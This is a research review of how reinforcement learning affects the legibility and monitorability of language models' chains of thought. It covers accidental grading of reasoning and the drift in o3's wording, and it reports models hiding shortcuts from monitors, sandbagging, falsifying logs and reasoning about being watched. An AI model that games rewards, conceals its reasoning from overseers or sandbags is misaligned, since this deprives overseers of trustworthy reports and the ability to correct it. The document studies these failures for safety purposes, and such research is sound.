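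The variety of training tasks may matter as well as their number. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of reward-seeking reasoning, in which a model thinks explicitly about what will earn reward. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to dominate by the end. Variety favors habits that help with every kind of task, because training reinforces them more often than tricks that help with only one. Shorthand for "the grader wants this" would also help across tasks, so the result plausibly extends to language, although the toy model doesn't test that.

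### Spillover from the visible answer

Grading only a model's answers can still change its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens when a grader penalises bad behaviour in the output.

Rewarding a model for safe-looking answers may also make its reasoning look safe, in two ways. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so learning to write safe-looking answers may generalise to the reasoning. Second, each token depends on the tokens before it, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely. When that answer gets a high reward, the update reinforces every token in the attempt, including the reasoning.

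Suppose a coding model gets a lower score if its final summary mentions a skipped test. In some attempts the model writes "I'll skip the failing test" in its reasoning, and it tends to repeat this in the summary. In others it writes only "tidy the test suite", and its summary is equally vague. The vague attempts score higher, so the model learns to write vaguer reasoning even though no grader read it.

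Spillover grows with the number of updates in which a grader judges how the answer looks, and with how much of the reward depends on that judgment. It should be weak where a program checks only a number, as in the question about the divisors of 360. Extra RL compute therefore adds much more spillover when developers use it on tasks where a model grades prose than when they use it on mathematics.

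The developer can block the second route by applying the output penalty only to the answer's tokens. The first route is harder to block while the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. The paper tests a mitigation for each route and reports that together they improve the trade-off between monitorability and performance.

Spillover may even make reasoning more legible, since people generally want answers in clear prose and the model may carry that style into its reasoning. In the coding example, "tidy the test suite" is good English, but it makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

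### Pressure on the reasoning itself

The harm is easiest to see when a grader reads the chain of thought and its score affects the reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open talk of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

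If those features are a fair count of shortcuts, the number rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Words about cheating therefore declined much faster than admitted cheats, and a monitor that searched for keywords would have been badly misleading.

In a comparable run that Google did after hiding the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although we can't infer from one small run how fast the decline would happen in a large one.

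*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes a way to predict which rewards will do this. It splits the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning text, and classifies the two as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. They were in conflict in Google's run. A shortcut could earn the output reward, but writing about it incurred the penalty, so the model did best by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A reward for avoiding semicolons would be orthogonal, because it has nothing to do with whether the model cheats.

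The damage from a conflicting reward grows with the product of how many attempts the grader affects, how strongly their reasoning changes its score, and how long the run is. A mistake that is harmless in a small experiment could therefore matter at frontier scale. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines this problem at OpenAI, where some graders had seen the reasoning of models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the RL episodes for several models, including Mythos.

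The reviewer supposes that GPT-5.4 Thinking's RL run contained ten trillion tokens and that seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time. The pressure would then equal that of grading 1.5 billion tokens at full strength, which could be more than in almost any published experiment on how fast RL damages monitorability. The calculation assumes that weak pressure on many attempts has the same effect as strong pressure on proportionately fewer attempts. Theory supports this for small updates, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it.

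OpenAI's experiments are partly reassuring. In all but one, the pressure reached more samples than in any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI tracked changed little. The reviewer largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion but points out that other properties may change at different speeds. A model might stop making rare admissions of bad motives long before its general style changed. That would take much less training than making the whole text unreadable, and a test of overall monitorability could easily miss the change.

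### What holds the language in place

The first restraint is the model's starting habits. Pretraining on human text makes ordinary wording common and private codes extremely rare, and the equation for rare styles implies that such codes need very many updates to spread. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes the same tendency as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. If plain and strange reasoning work equally well, the plain style has a large advantage because it starts out more common.

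A model usually begins RL after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate selected examples, many of them written by other models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced two odd traits of a Gemini model, confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written its examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the examples removed the traits, while deleting the prompts did not. Both readable and drifted reasoning could pass from one model to the next in this way. A new RL run may therefore start from language that an earlier run has already changed. In that case, the new run's compute would understate how much training shaped the model's style.

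A second restraint is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. The training then maximises

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where x is the problem, y is an attempt, R is the reward, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the attempts that the current model writes. It is zero if the two models give every attempt the same probability. The constant β sets the price of moving away.

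The best solution to this objective gives each attempt a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(R/β). In the length-penalty example, if every attempt is correct and a terse one earns 0.02 more, this solution multiplies the reference model's odds of a terse attempt by e^(0.02/β). If 20% of attempts were terse at the start, the share settles at 23% with β = 0.1, at 65% with β = 0.01 and at practically 100% with β = 0.001. The final share does not depend on the number of updates. With a fixed reference model and a large enough β, more RL compute therefore brings the style to its limit sooner and then stops changing it.

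In practice the penalty is often much weaker than this suggests. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, which divided the run into 26 periods. Even with β = 0.1, a terse style that grew as much as the penalty allowed in each period would go from 20% of attempts to 98% over the run. The penalty also applies to useful changes, so a developer who wants large gains from RL has a reason to keep it small. It compares only the probabilities of texts, so it would not detect a word that took on a new meaning but appeared in the same places as before.

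The third restraint is the length of the problems. A model that has written 20,000 tokens must still be able to use what it wrote at the beginning, and it learned to read from human text. If unclear notes caused an error in 1% of steps, a chain of 100 dependent steps would avoid such errors only 37% of the time. RL on long problems should therefore penalize vague notes. But it rewards text that the model can use, whether or not people can read it, and training can make the model better at reading its own shorthand while making that shorthand more common. As this happens, the restraint does less to keep the reasoning readable to people.

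The last restraint is that on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current attempts, tends to keep it closer to the starting model than training on examples from elsewhere does. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) found that models trained with on-policy RL forgot less of what they could already do than models trained on such examples, for the same gain on a new task. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the starting model on that task.

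The smallest change that makes a model always answer a question correctly is to drop the wrong attempts and keep the right ones in their old proportions. If a quarter of the attempts were right, as in the divisor example, this change has a KL divergence of ln 4, or about 1.4. If one in a thousand was right, it is still only about 6.9. On-policy RL moves towards this minimal change because it reweights attempts the model already makes, whereas worked examples from another source can bring in a completely different style.

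For the model whose terse attempts at a problem succeed 60% of the time and whose plain ones succeed 50%, terse attempts make up 20% of all attempts but 23% of the successful ones. Once the model gets that problem right every time, the terse style has no further advantage on it. But a new problem starts the process again from 23%, and after ten such problems the share would reach 61% if the habit carried over fully from each to the next. So although RL makes only a small change on each problem, a long series of problems that favour the same style can still change the language a lot. This drift requires problems that the model has not yet mastered, while a length penalty has most of its effect on problems that it has.

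### Repairs and their cost

These restraints mostly exist for reasons other than keeping reasoning readable. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a review of published training recipes, calls today's mostly readable reasoning a "happy accident" that developers should take care to preserve. Two methods are designed to protect or restore readability.

DeepSeek-AI's language-consistency reward for R1, the share of words in the target language, is the simpler of them. The company tested it on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The model's language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, math scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. That loss is small, but the fix is narrow, since the reward only counts words. Because the choice of language has little to do with whether the model cheats,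 this reward is probably close to orthogonal, and so less dangerous than a penalty for admitting shortcuts.

The other method targets the connection between the reasoning and the output. Its measure is mutual information, which for a prompt X, reasoning C and output Y is

I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already has the prompt. Suppose a model cheats on half its tasks and the prompt gives no clue about which ones. A reader with only the prompt then has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model will cheat on the next task. The reasoning removes that whole bit if it always shows whether the model will cheat, and none of it if it is unrelated to the choice.

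*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) turns this quantity into a training objective that needs no human labels. Training on it restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three test models with degraded reasoning, and it also helped models whose reasoning was intact. Monitors that read the reasoning became better at predicting unsafe behaviour, as did probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. These gains came with more faithful reasoning.

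One drawback of the researchers' proposal is that it adds a stage of training to current practice. Another is that it optimises the reasoning text, which developers such as OpenAI have so far tried to avoid on their frontier models. This objective is safer than a penalty for bad thoughts because it rewards text that predicts the output, whether the output is good or bad, so a model that cheats gets a higher reward if its reasoning shows the cheating.

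High mutual information still does not guarantee that a person or a monitor can read the text. An earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), showed that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a monitor may fail to extract what the text contains. If a model wrote "vantage" before every cheat and never otherwise, the word would carry the full bit of information, but a monitor that had not learned its meaning could not use it to detect cheating.

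## Is reasoning trained with RL harder to read?

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) provides the measurement that comes up most often in this debate. Jose gave reasoning models difficult questions and had GPT-4o grade their chains of thought for illegibility, with higher scores for text that made less sense. DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the usual answer choices, and its average score was 4.3. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, scored 4.6, Alibaba's QwQ scored 3.8, and smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 scored about 3.3. We would expect this order if RL damages readability, since the imitators had no RL of their own.

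The R1 score turned out to depend on which company was running the model. Jose had reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to outside hosts, and every request had gone to a host called Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita:

| Host | Mean illegibility | Attempts scoring 7 or more | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
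|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.3 | 20% | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 0% | 41% | 31% | 29% |

R1 was both less legible and less capable when run through Targon than through Novita. On questions where its average illegibility through Targon was 7 or more, it failed 78% of the time, compared with 48% on the same questions through Novita. The gibberish therefore probably came from a fault in how Targon ran the model. Jose accepted this and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had also heard that GPT-4o gave some legible reasoning too high an illegibility score because it was hard to follow.

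Two of Jose's other results seem to conflict at first. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that the models did considerably worse when Jose removed the illegible parts of their reasoning. But when Jose drew 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness had very little overall correlation, although on many individual questions accuracy went up or down with legibility.

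Both can be true. Suppose a model works out a molecular mass in a garbled passage and needs the number later. Deleting the passage removes the number, so the answer gets worse. Another attempt that does the same calculation in plain English also has the number, so it does just as well. The deletion test suggests that the models were using the garbled text, but it doesn't show that garbled wording works better than plain wording, which it would have to do for RL to favour it.

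*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a LessWrong post, describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and discusses the limits of using a language model as the judge. Researchers could instead test what a reader can do with the text.

### Can a weaker model use the reasoning?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. The problems were competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The researchers cut each chain of thought off at successive points and gave the beginning to a much weaker model, which had to finish the problem. Their main score, transfer utility, is

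transfer utility = average of μ(x) over all cut-off points x

where μ(x) is the share of problems the weaker model gets right after seeing the first x% of the reasoning. If the reasoning raises the weaker model's accuracy steadily from 20% to 80%, it scores 50%. If accuracy stays at 20% until the last tenth and then jumps to 80%, it scores 26%. The researchers used only problems that all twelve models had solved, so wrong solutions can't explain a low score.

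Kimi K2 Thinking came first, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B second and DeepSeek-R1 third. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve, came eleventh, ahead of only Mistral's Magistral Small. The paper's conclusion that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest is too strong, because Kimi K2 and R1 were the third and fourth most accurate models and had two of the three best transfer scores. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. Correlating only the twelve models' overall ranks gives about −0.17, which could easily be chance. Length has a clearer effect, with a correlation of +0.68, because models that wrote more gave the weak reader more information to use.

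Transfer utility measures both how legible a chain of thought is and how completely it covers the steps, so one written in clear English would still score badly if it skipped steps. Nobody has checked whether the scores match what human readers can follow. The scores have some practical meaning, though, because on mathematics problems weak monitors were more precise at flagging wrong reasoning from the high-scoring models.

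Roytburg and colleagues think differences in legibility are largely side effects of post-training choices, because developers rarely train for legibility itself. Their example is GPT-OSS-120B, whose condensed reasoning reflects an emphasis on efficiency. The ranking also provides some evidence against the idea that more RL simply makes reasoning less usable. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which learned to reason by imitating R1 and had no RL of its own, ranked tenth, while R1 ranked third, although the two models also differ in size.

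Whether a text is usable also depends on who reads it. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) compared reasoning text from four frontier models. This text may differ somewhat from what the models write in normal use. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was the shortest, and a compression program shrank it the least, so it contained the least repetition. On 80 competition mathematics problems, its reasoning had a median of 27 distinct passages, against 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 136 for Claude Sonnet 5. On one algebra problem, Sol explained that a + b + c = 3 because b and c differ, while Astra wrote "so sum3".

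The researchers then removed the final answers and gave the reasoning to other models, which had to answer without reasoning themselves. Strong models came close to Astra's accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano fell well short of it, though with reasoning from Sol or Opus they were only slightly less accurate than the model that wrote it. Models sometimes answered wrongly even when the right answer was still in the reasoning they were given. But even the weak models did much better with Astra's reasoning than without it, so it is far from gibberish.

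This matters for oversight, because a developer may want a small, cheap model to read a large one's reasoning. It is less informative about RL, because Astra differs from the other three models in its pretraining and everything after it, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

### The same model, trained in two ways

A better test is to train copies of the same model in different ways. Sullivan and Koller trained each of three small base models five times with RL that rewarded correct answers and five times with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The task was GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They then gave three small chat models part of each chain of thought, without the question, and had them predict the trained model's answer. A prediction counted as correct if it matched that answer, even when the answer itself was wrong.

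| Model | Accuracy before training | After RL | After fine-tuning | Legibility, RL minus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The last column is the area between two curves that show how often the readers guessed correctly as they saw more of the text. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after fine-tuning, but RL made practically no difference for Qwen.

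Sullivan and Koller think the reason is that the task was new to Llama and Gemma. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its measured gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had to discover how to solve them, and developed new ways of writing as they did. If this is right, drift should be worst on the frontier problems for which developers most need RL. But the evidence comes from three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its skill at word problems.

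The RL text was not very strange either. One question gave $100 as the price of grooming a dog, and a Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100". Another calculation read 2 − 25 = 23, which is backwards but leads to the right answer. A person with the question in front of them could follow both. The comparison also favours fine-tuning, which taught the models to copy clear worked solutions. It shows that the RL text was harder to follow than these imitations, but not whether RL made the models' text harder to follow than it was before training.

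The researchers also had models read the reasoning of copies trained the same way from different random seeds. For Llama and Gemma, the RL copies understood one another's reasoning less well than the fine-tuned copies did, which suggests that each RL run changed the reasoning in a different way. A developer therefore couldn't count on another copy to understand reasoning that people can't.

Other experiments have found that RL improves the reasoning text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether an outside verifier can reach the model's answer from its reasoning. This measure improved during RL when supervised training came first.

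RL can also change which language a model reasons in. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning reverted to the model's dominant language as RL continued. In one small model, rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a language reward restored it without reducing accuracy.

### What o3 wrote

The strangest published reasoning comes from OpenAI's models, especially o3. OpenAI released passages from late in o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. In one test, o3 had instructions not to write code for its intermediate calculations. Its reasoning about whether anyone would notice if it did included the sentence "They can inspect vantage of conversation". In another test, o3 had to choose whether to give a review board an honest copy of its survey answers, and its reasoning included "The final reward of this conversation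 (makes illusions) may test".

In context, "vantage" probably means something like a view or a record. "Makes illusions" has no obvious meaning, but the rest of the sentence still shows that the model is thinking about its reward. Some reasoning from GPT-5 is harder to read. A passage from an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, includes the line "Ear illusions", and nothing around it explains the phrase.

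According to *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, the odd words became much more frequent over capabilities training, and increased even faster on GPQA than on alignment tests. On GPQA, o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in ordinary web text. So tests that invite a model to think about being watched can't fully explain the odd words.

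Some of o3's strangeness seems to have a different source, however. The released model's long strings of repeated words are largely missing from passages from before safety training. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on reasoning text during safety training, which may have produced the repetition. Words such as "watchers" had already taken on new meanings before then.

Some of these habits persisted in later OpenAI models. "Marinade" and "illusions" still appeared in the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops. The later models may have inherited their style from o3's reasoning, in which case they are not independent evidence of RL's effects.

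### Is drift the default?

Some researchers conclude from o3 that the meanings of words will drift under outcome-based RL unless a developer prevents it, though they don't claim that models are inventing whole languages. Skeptics reply that outsiders have seen only a small selection of o3's reasoning, that the worst features of that reasoning came from safety training, and that the rest is readable once you learn how o3 uses words. They add that nothing comparable has appeared in other developers' models.

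The word counts largely remove the worry about selection. A better question is whether readers can learn the new usage. They can learn that "watchers" means the grader, but only after somebody notices the word is being used differently, which was hard to spot in o3. If each training run drifts in its own way, as Sullivan and Koller's small models did, monitors will have to learn a new usage for each model.

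Skeptics have a stronger case about shorthand. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. On puzzles about the order of events, V3.2 drops more verbs and spaces the longer it reasons, and it abbreviates the animal names that label the events. These abbreviations can take more tokens than the full names. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one passage takes 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 with the names written out. If the penalty had taught the model an efficient code, the abbreviations should save tokens.

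DeepSeek's model also sometimes writes a wrong Chinese character that sounds like the right one, as people do when they type by sound. Both habits look like imitations of people's hasty notes, so a reader who can follow such notes should be able to follow text with these habits. But imitation doesn't explain the special use of "watchers", which arose during RL.

Sullivan and Koller offer mathematical support for the other side. They define the language drift of a model π as

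LD(π) = E[KL(P ‖ π)]

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and the average is over prompts. They prove that RL on final answers allows drift to grow without limit, while fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does not. This shows what RL permits, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show how much drift a real run will produce. They also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and infer that developers can't keep reasoning monitorable at the frontier without losing performance.

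That inference depends on counting answers as part of the language. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people write but gets the answer wrong only 1% of the time. Its drift is 0.14. If its reasoning stays the same but its error rate falls to one in a million, its drift rises to 1.06, and at zero errors it is infinite.

Sullivan and Koller reply that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that keeps human reasoning would have to write mistaken arguments before correct answers, so the arguments must have come to mean something else. But the model could instead write, in plain English, the correct argument that people rarely find. That would count as drift under their definition, but it would be no harder to read. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that high reward requires unreadable text.

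Claude is the usual counterexample to drift, because Anthropic's models are trained with RL and still reason in fairly ordinary English. But Claude's reasoning has itself been under training pressure, so its readability may not show what RL alone does. By Anthropic's account, it trained directly on its models' reasoning until Claude 4.5, and later models still learned from reasoning that earlier ones had written. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic then accidentally graded the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It adds that if developers use these models to start off the reasoning of future ones, the new models could partially inherit obfuscated thinking.

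So we can't conclude from Claude that reasoning stays readable when nobody trains it to be, but Claude is hardly evidence for drift either. A grader that saw the reasoning but wasn't told to judge it may have done little to make it clearer, and direct training on o3's reasoning seems to have made it harder to read. Claude's readable starting point may matter more than either kind of training.

A similar problem affects Gemini, Grok and most other models whose reasoning people find readable, because outsiders rarely know how much pressure a developer put on the text. People who believe in drift can attribute any readable model to hidden pressure, while skeptics can blame a faulty setup whenever a model is unreadable. Runs with a published recipe are more informative. The best large example is R1-Zero, whose reasoning became hard to read under rewards that ignored its wording. This is evidence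 for drift, but R1-Zero's text was still much closer to ordinary language than o3's, and no other developer is known to have produced reasoning as strange as o3's. Some drift looks likely under outcome-only RL, but the case for treating o3 as typical is weak.

### Does any dataset relate legibility to RL compute?

None of these studies plots legibility against RL compute. Roytburg and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Jose compared finished models, while Sullivan and Koller compared selected checkpoints from two kinds of training.

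OpenAI's counts of words such as "watchers" in o3's reasoning come closest to answering this question, because they follow one model through successive checkpoints of part of its RL training. Such words became more common, and longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify logs, the share of attempts that discussed grading or oversight rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. But OpenAI published no compute figures for the checkpoints, and the word counts come from five alignment tests. The researchers also chose the words because they had noticed them in the reasoning, and counting them doesn't measure how readable the whole text is.

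Comparing a model's legibility only before and after RL leaves open very different forecasts for larger runs. Suppose legibility falls from 4 to 3, on a scale from 0 to 4, over a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the whole fall came early, while the model was settling into a style, a run ten times larger would also end at 3. If legibility fell by half a point for every tenfold increase in compute after the first 10²² FLOP, the larger run would end at 2.5. If it fell in proportion to compute, it would reach 0 less than halfway through the larger run. To distinguish these cases, a developer would have to save checkpoints at several levels of RL compute and have the same reader grade them on the same problems. The developer would also need to repeat the run from other random seeds, since Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that two runs of the same recipe can drift in different directions.

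## What happens to monitorability as an RL run gets longer?

Researchers have better checkpoint data on monitorability and some related properties than on legibility. They get this data by saving copies of a model at intervals during its RL training and running the same tests on each. In most of these runs, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level. The exceptions depend on what the model was trained on and what the researchers measured.

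### How the score works

Most of this work uses a score that OpenAI introduced with the 13 evaluations in its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each one, a monitor reads an attempt and judges whether it has some property, such as reliance on a hint. The score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags an attempt that has the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears an attempt that doesn't. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating attempts and clears 95% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags half of all attempts at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only 2% of attempts cheat, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time but scores zero because it catches no cheating.

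Tests with hints need a correction, because the model would have given some of the hinted answers anyway. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* sets out this correction in full. Its tests add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. Suppose the model picks B 10% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint then explains only 80% of the B answers. If the monitor flags 64% of all the B answers, its true positive rate is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8.

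### A rise, then a plateau

OpenAI applied its evaluations to checkpoints from two of its frontier RL runs. Monitorability increased over the early steps and then changed little. The company concluded that RL at the scale of late 2025 did not materially degrade monitorability. It also stressed that it had tested only two runs and that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability, for instance because length limits give a model an incentive to reason less.

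The early rise may partly reflect longer reasoning. OpenAI found that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer, and RL often lengthens a model's reasoning, as it did for R1-Zero. Suppose an early checkpoint writes 2,000 tokens per question and scores 0.60 on monitorability, but would score 0.70 if it wrote 8,000. A later checkpoint that writes 8,000 tokens and scores 0.65 would look like an improvement, even though it is less monitorable than the early one at the same length. Comparing checkpoints at equal length would separate the effect of longer reasoning from the other effects of training.

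A monitorability score can stay level even as the language of the reasoning changes, because garbled text can still score well. During o3's capabilities training, words such as "watchers" took on new meanings, but OpenAI's monitor could still pick out reasoning about grading and oversight.

The average also hides differences between tests. OpenAI's models were very monitorable on most tests, but much less so on one that uses moral disputes to check whether a monitor can tell that the model is trying to please the user.

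### When there is nothing left to catch

One apparent decline in monitorability late in a frontier run turned out to be a measurement error. It occurred on a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, in which the prompt gives the model a reason to hide what it knows and suggests a wrong answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that by the later steps this prompt hardly affected the model's answers, so the score was mostly noise.

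The test compares 30 attempts with the prompt to 30 without it. Suppose the model has stopped sandbagging but makes honest mistakes, and by luck it gives the suggested wrong answer eight times with the prompt and five times without. The original method kept every question with a positive difference, so it would treat three of the eight wrong answers as sandbagging. A good monitor would correctly find no sandbagging in the reasoning, but would get a true positive rate of zero. With enough such questions, the model would seem to be hiding its intentions.

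Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the attempts to check whether the prompt had a statistically clear effect, and compute the score from the rest. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions pass this check, and OpenAI considers the score too unreliable to report. This removes the evidence that RL made sandbagging harder to detect, but the late part of the run also provides no evidence that a monitor would still detect it.

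A similar uncertainty affects o3. During its capabilities training, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in writing rose from 2% to 20.6%, so its text revealed more about what it had noticed. But OpenAI also reports that a reader could not directly tell from the reasoning why the model took misaligned actions.

Between the end of that stage and release, reasoning about grading or oversight in a log-falsification test fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to leave its thoughts about oversight unwritten. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

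This problem will grow as models behave better in tests. Researchers can still test a monitor on harmless properties, such as which theorem a model used, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well such tests predict failures in real use.

### What the model trains on

OpenAI's runs can't show which features of RL caused the early rise. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* varied some of these features in two small open models that had already learned to write long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained them with RL for up to 800 steps on mathematics, code, science or instruction following, or on mixtures of these. The reward covered only correct answers and the required format, and the main monitor was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

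The gains below are averages for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge tests:

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early for every kind of data, as in OpenAI's runs. The table probably exaggerates the contrast between early and later gains. The first column uses the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so a lucky score raises it. The second column measures later gains from that same peak, so the same luck makes them look smaller. The decline for mathematics is too small to read much into.

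The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and significantly on code and sandbagging tests. Training on instruction-following data, where a model is rewarded for meeting explicit constraints, raised monitorability most consistently.

Instruction-following data also helped when it came late in training. The researchers trained both models for 600 steps on everything except instruction following, then for another 600 on instruction following alone. The smaller model reached a peak score of 0.57, compared with 0.42 when it never saw such data. Qwen3-4B reached 0.64 instead of 0.54. In these cases a longer RL run produced a more monitorable model. But the added steps also used different data, so the improvement is evidence about instruction-following data more than about RL compute in general.

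The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. After 400 steps, the smaller model had an average score of 0.39 when trained on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 when trained on hard ones. On mathematics tests alone, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. The researchers think the model got the hard problems right too rarely for RL to produce consistent patterns of reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller use a similar argument to explain why their Gemma models drifted less than their Llama models. Gemma solved fewer problems, so RL had less to reinforce and changed the model less. Training on very hard problems may therefore have little effect on how readable a model's language is. Problems the model solves occasionally would be a better test, because it learns most from those.

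Allowing longer attempts in training also lowered the score. With a limit of 4,096 tokens the smaller model averaged 0.36, and with a limit of 8,192 it averaged 0.29. OpenAI found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but its experiment let a finished model think for longer, which gives the monitor more to read. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* instead changed the limit during training, then tested all versions with the same limit. Its explanation is that a loose limit encourages diffuse or repetitive reasoning. So a developer who raises the context limit during a run could lose some monitorability even as the reasoning gets longer.

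Monitorability did not reliably improve as performance did. For the smaller model, scores and monitorability rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other subjects.

### Does the reasoning still lead to the answer?

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* also warns of a "false sense of monitorability". The researchers measured attention, which is how strongly the model draws on earlier parts of the text as it writes. When monitorability scores rose, the model tended to attend more to the prompt while writing its reasoning and answer, and less to the reasoning while writing its answer. A model could therefore mention a hint more often because it was paying more attention to the prompt, even if its answer depended less on the reasoning.

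The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the final answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability scores tended to follow the altered conclusion more often, which makes it less likely that the scores give a false sense of monitorability for that model. For the smaller model, the two measures agreed on mathematics but less consistently in other domains.

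In models that reason about images, RL can make answers less consistent with the reasoning that precedes them. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. They used questions mainly about counting and spatial relations, and a reward based on the final answer and the format. As training continued, accuracy rose, but the answer more often contradicted the conclusion of the reasoning. For example, a model might argue that a car faces left and then answer "right". Its reasoning is legible, but a monitor that relied on it would mispredict the model's answer.

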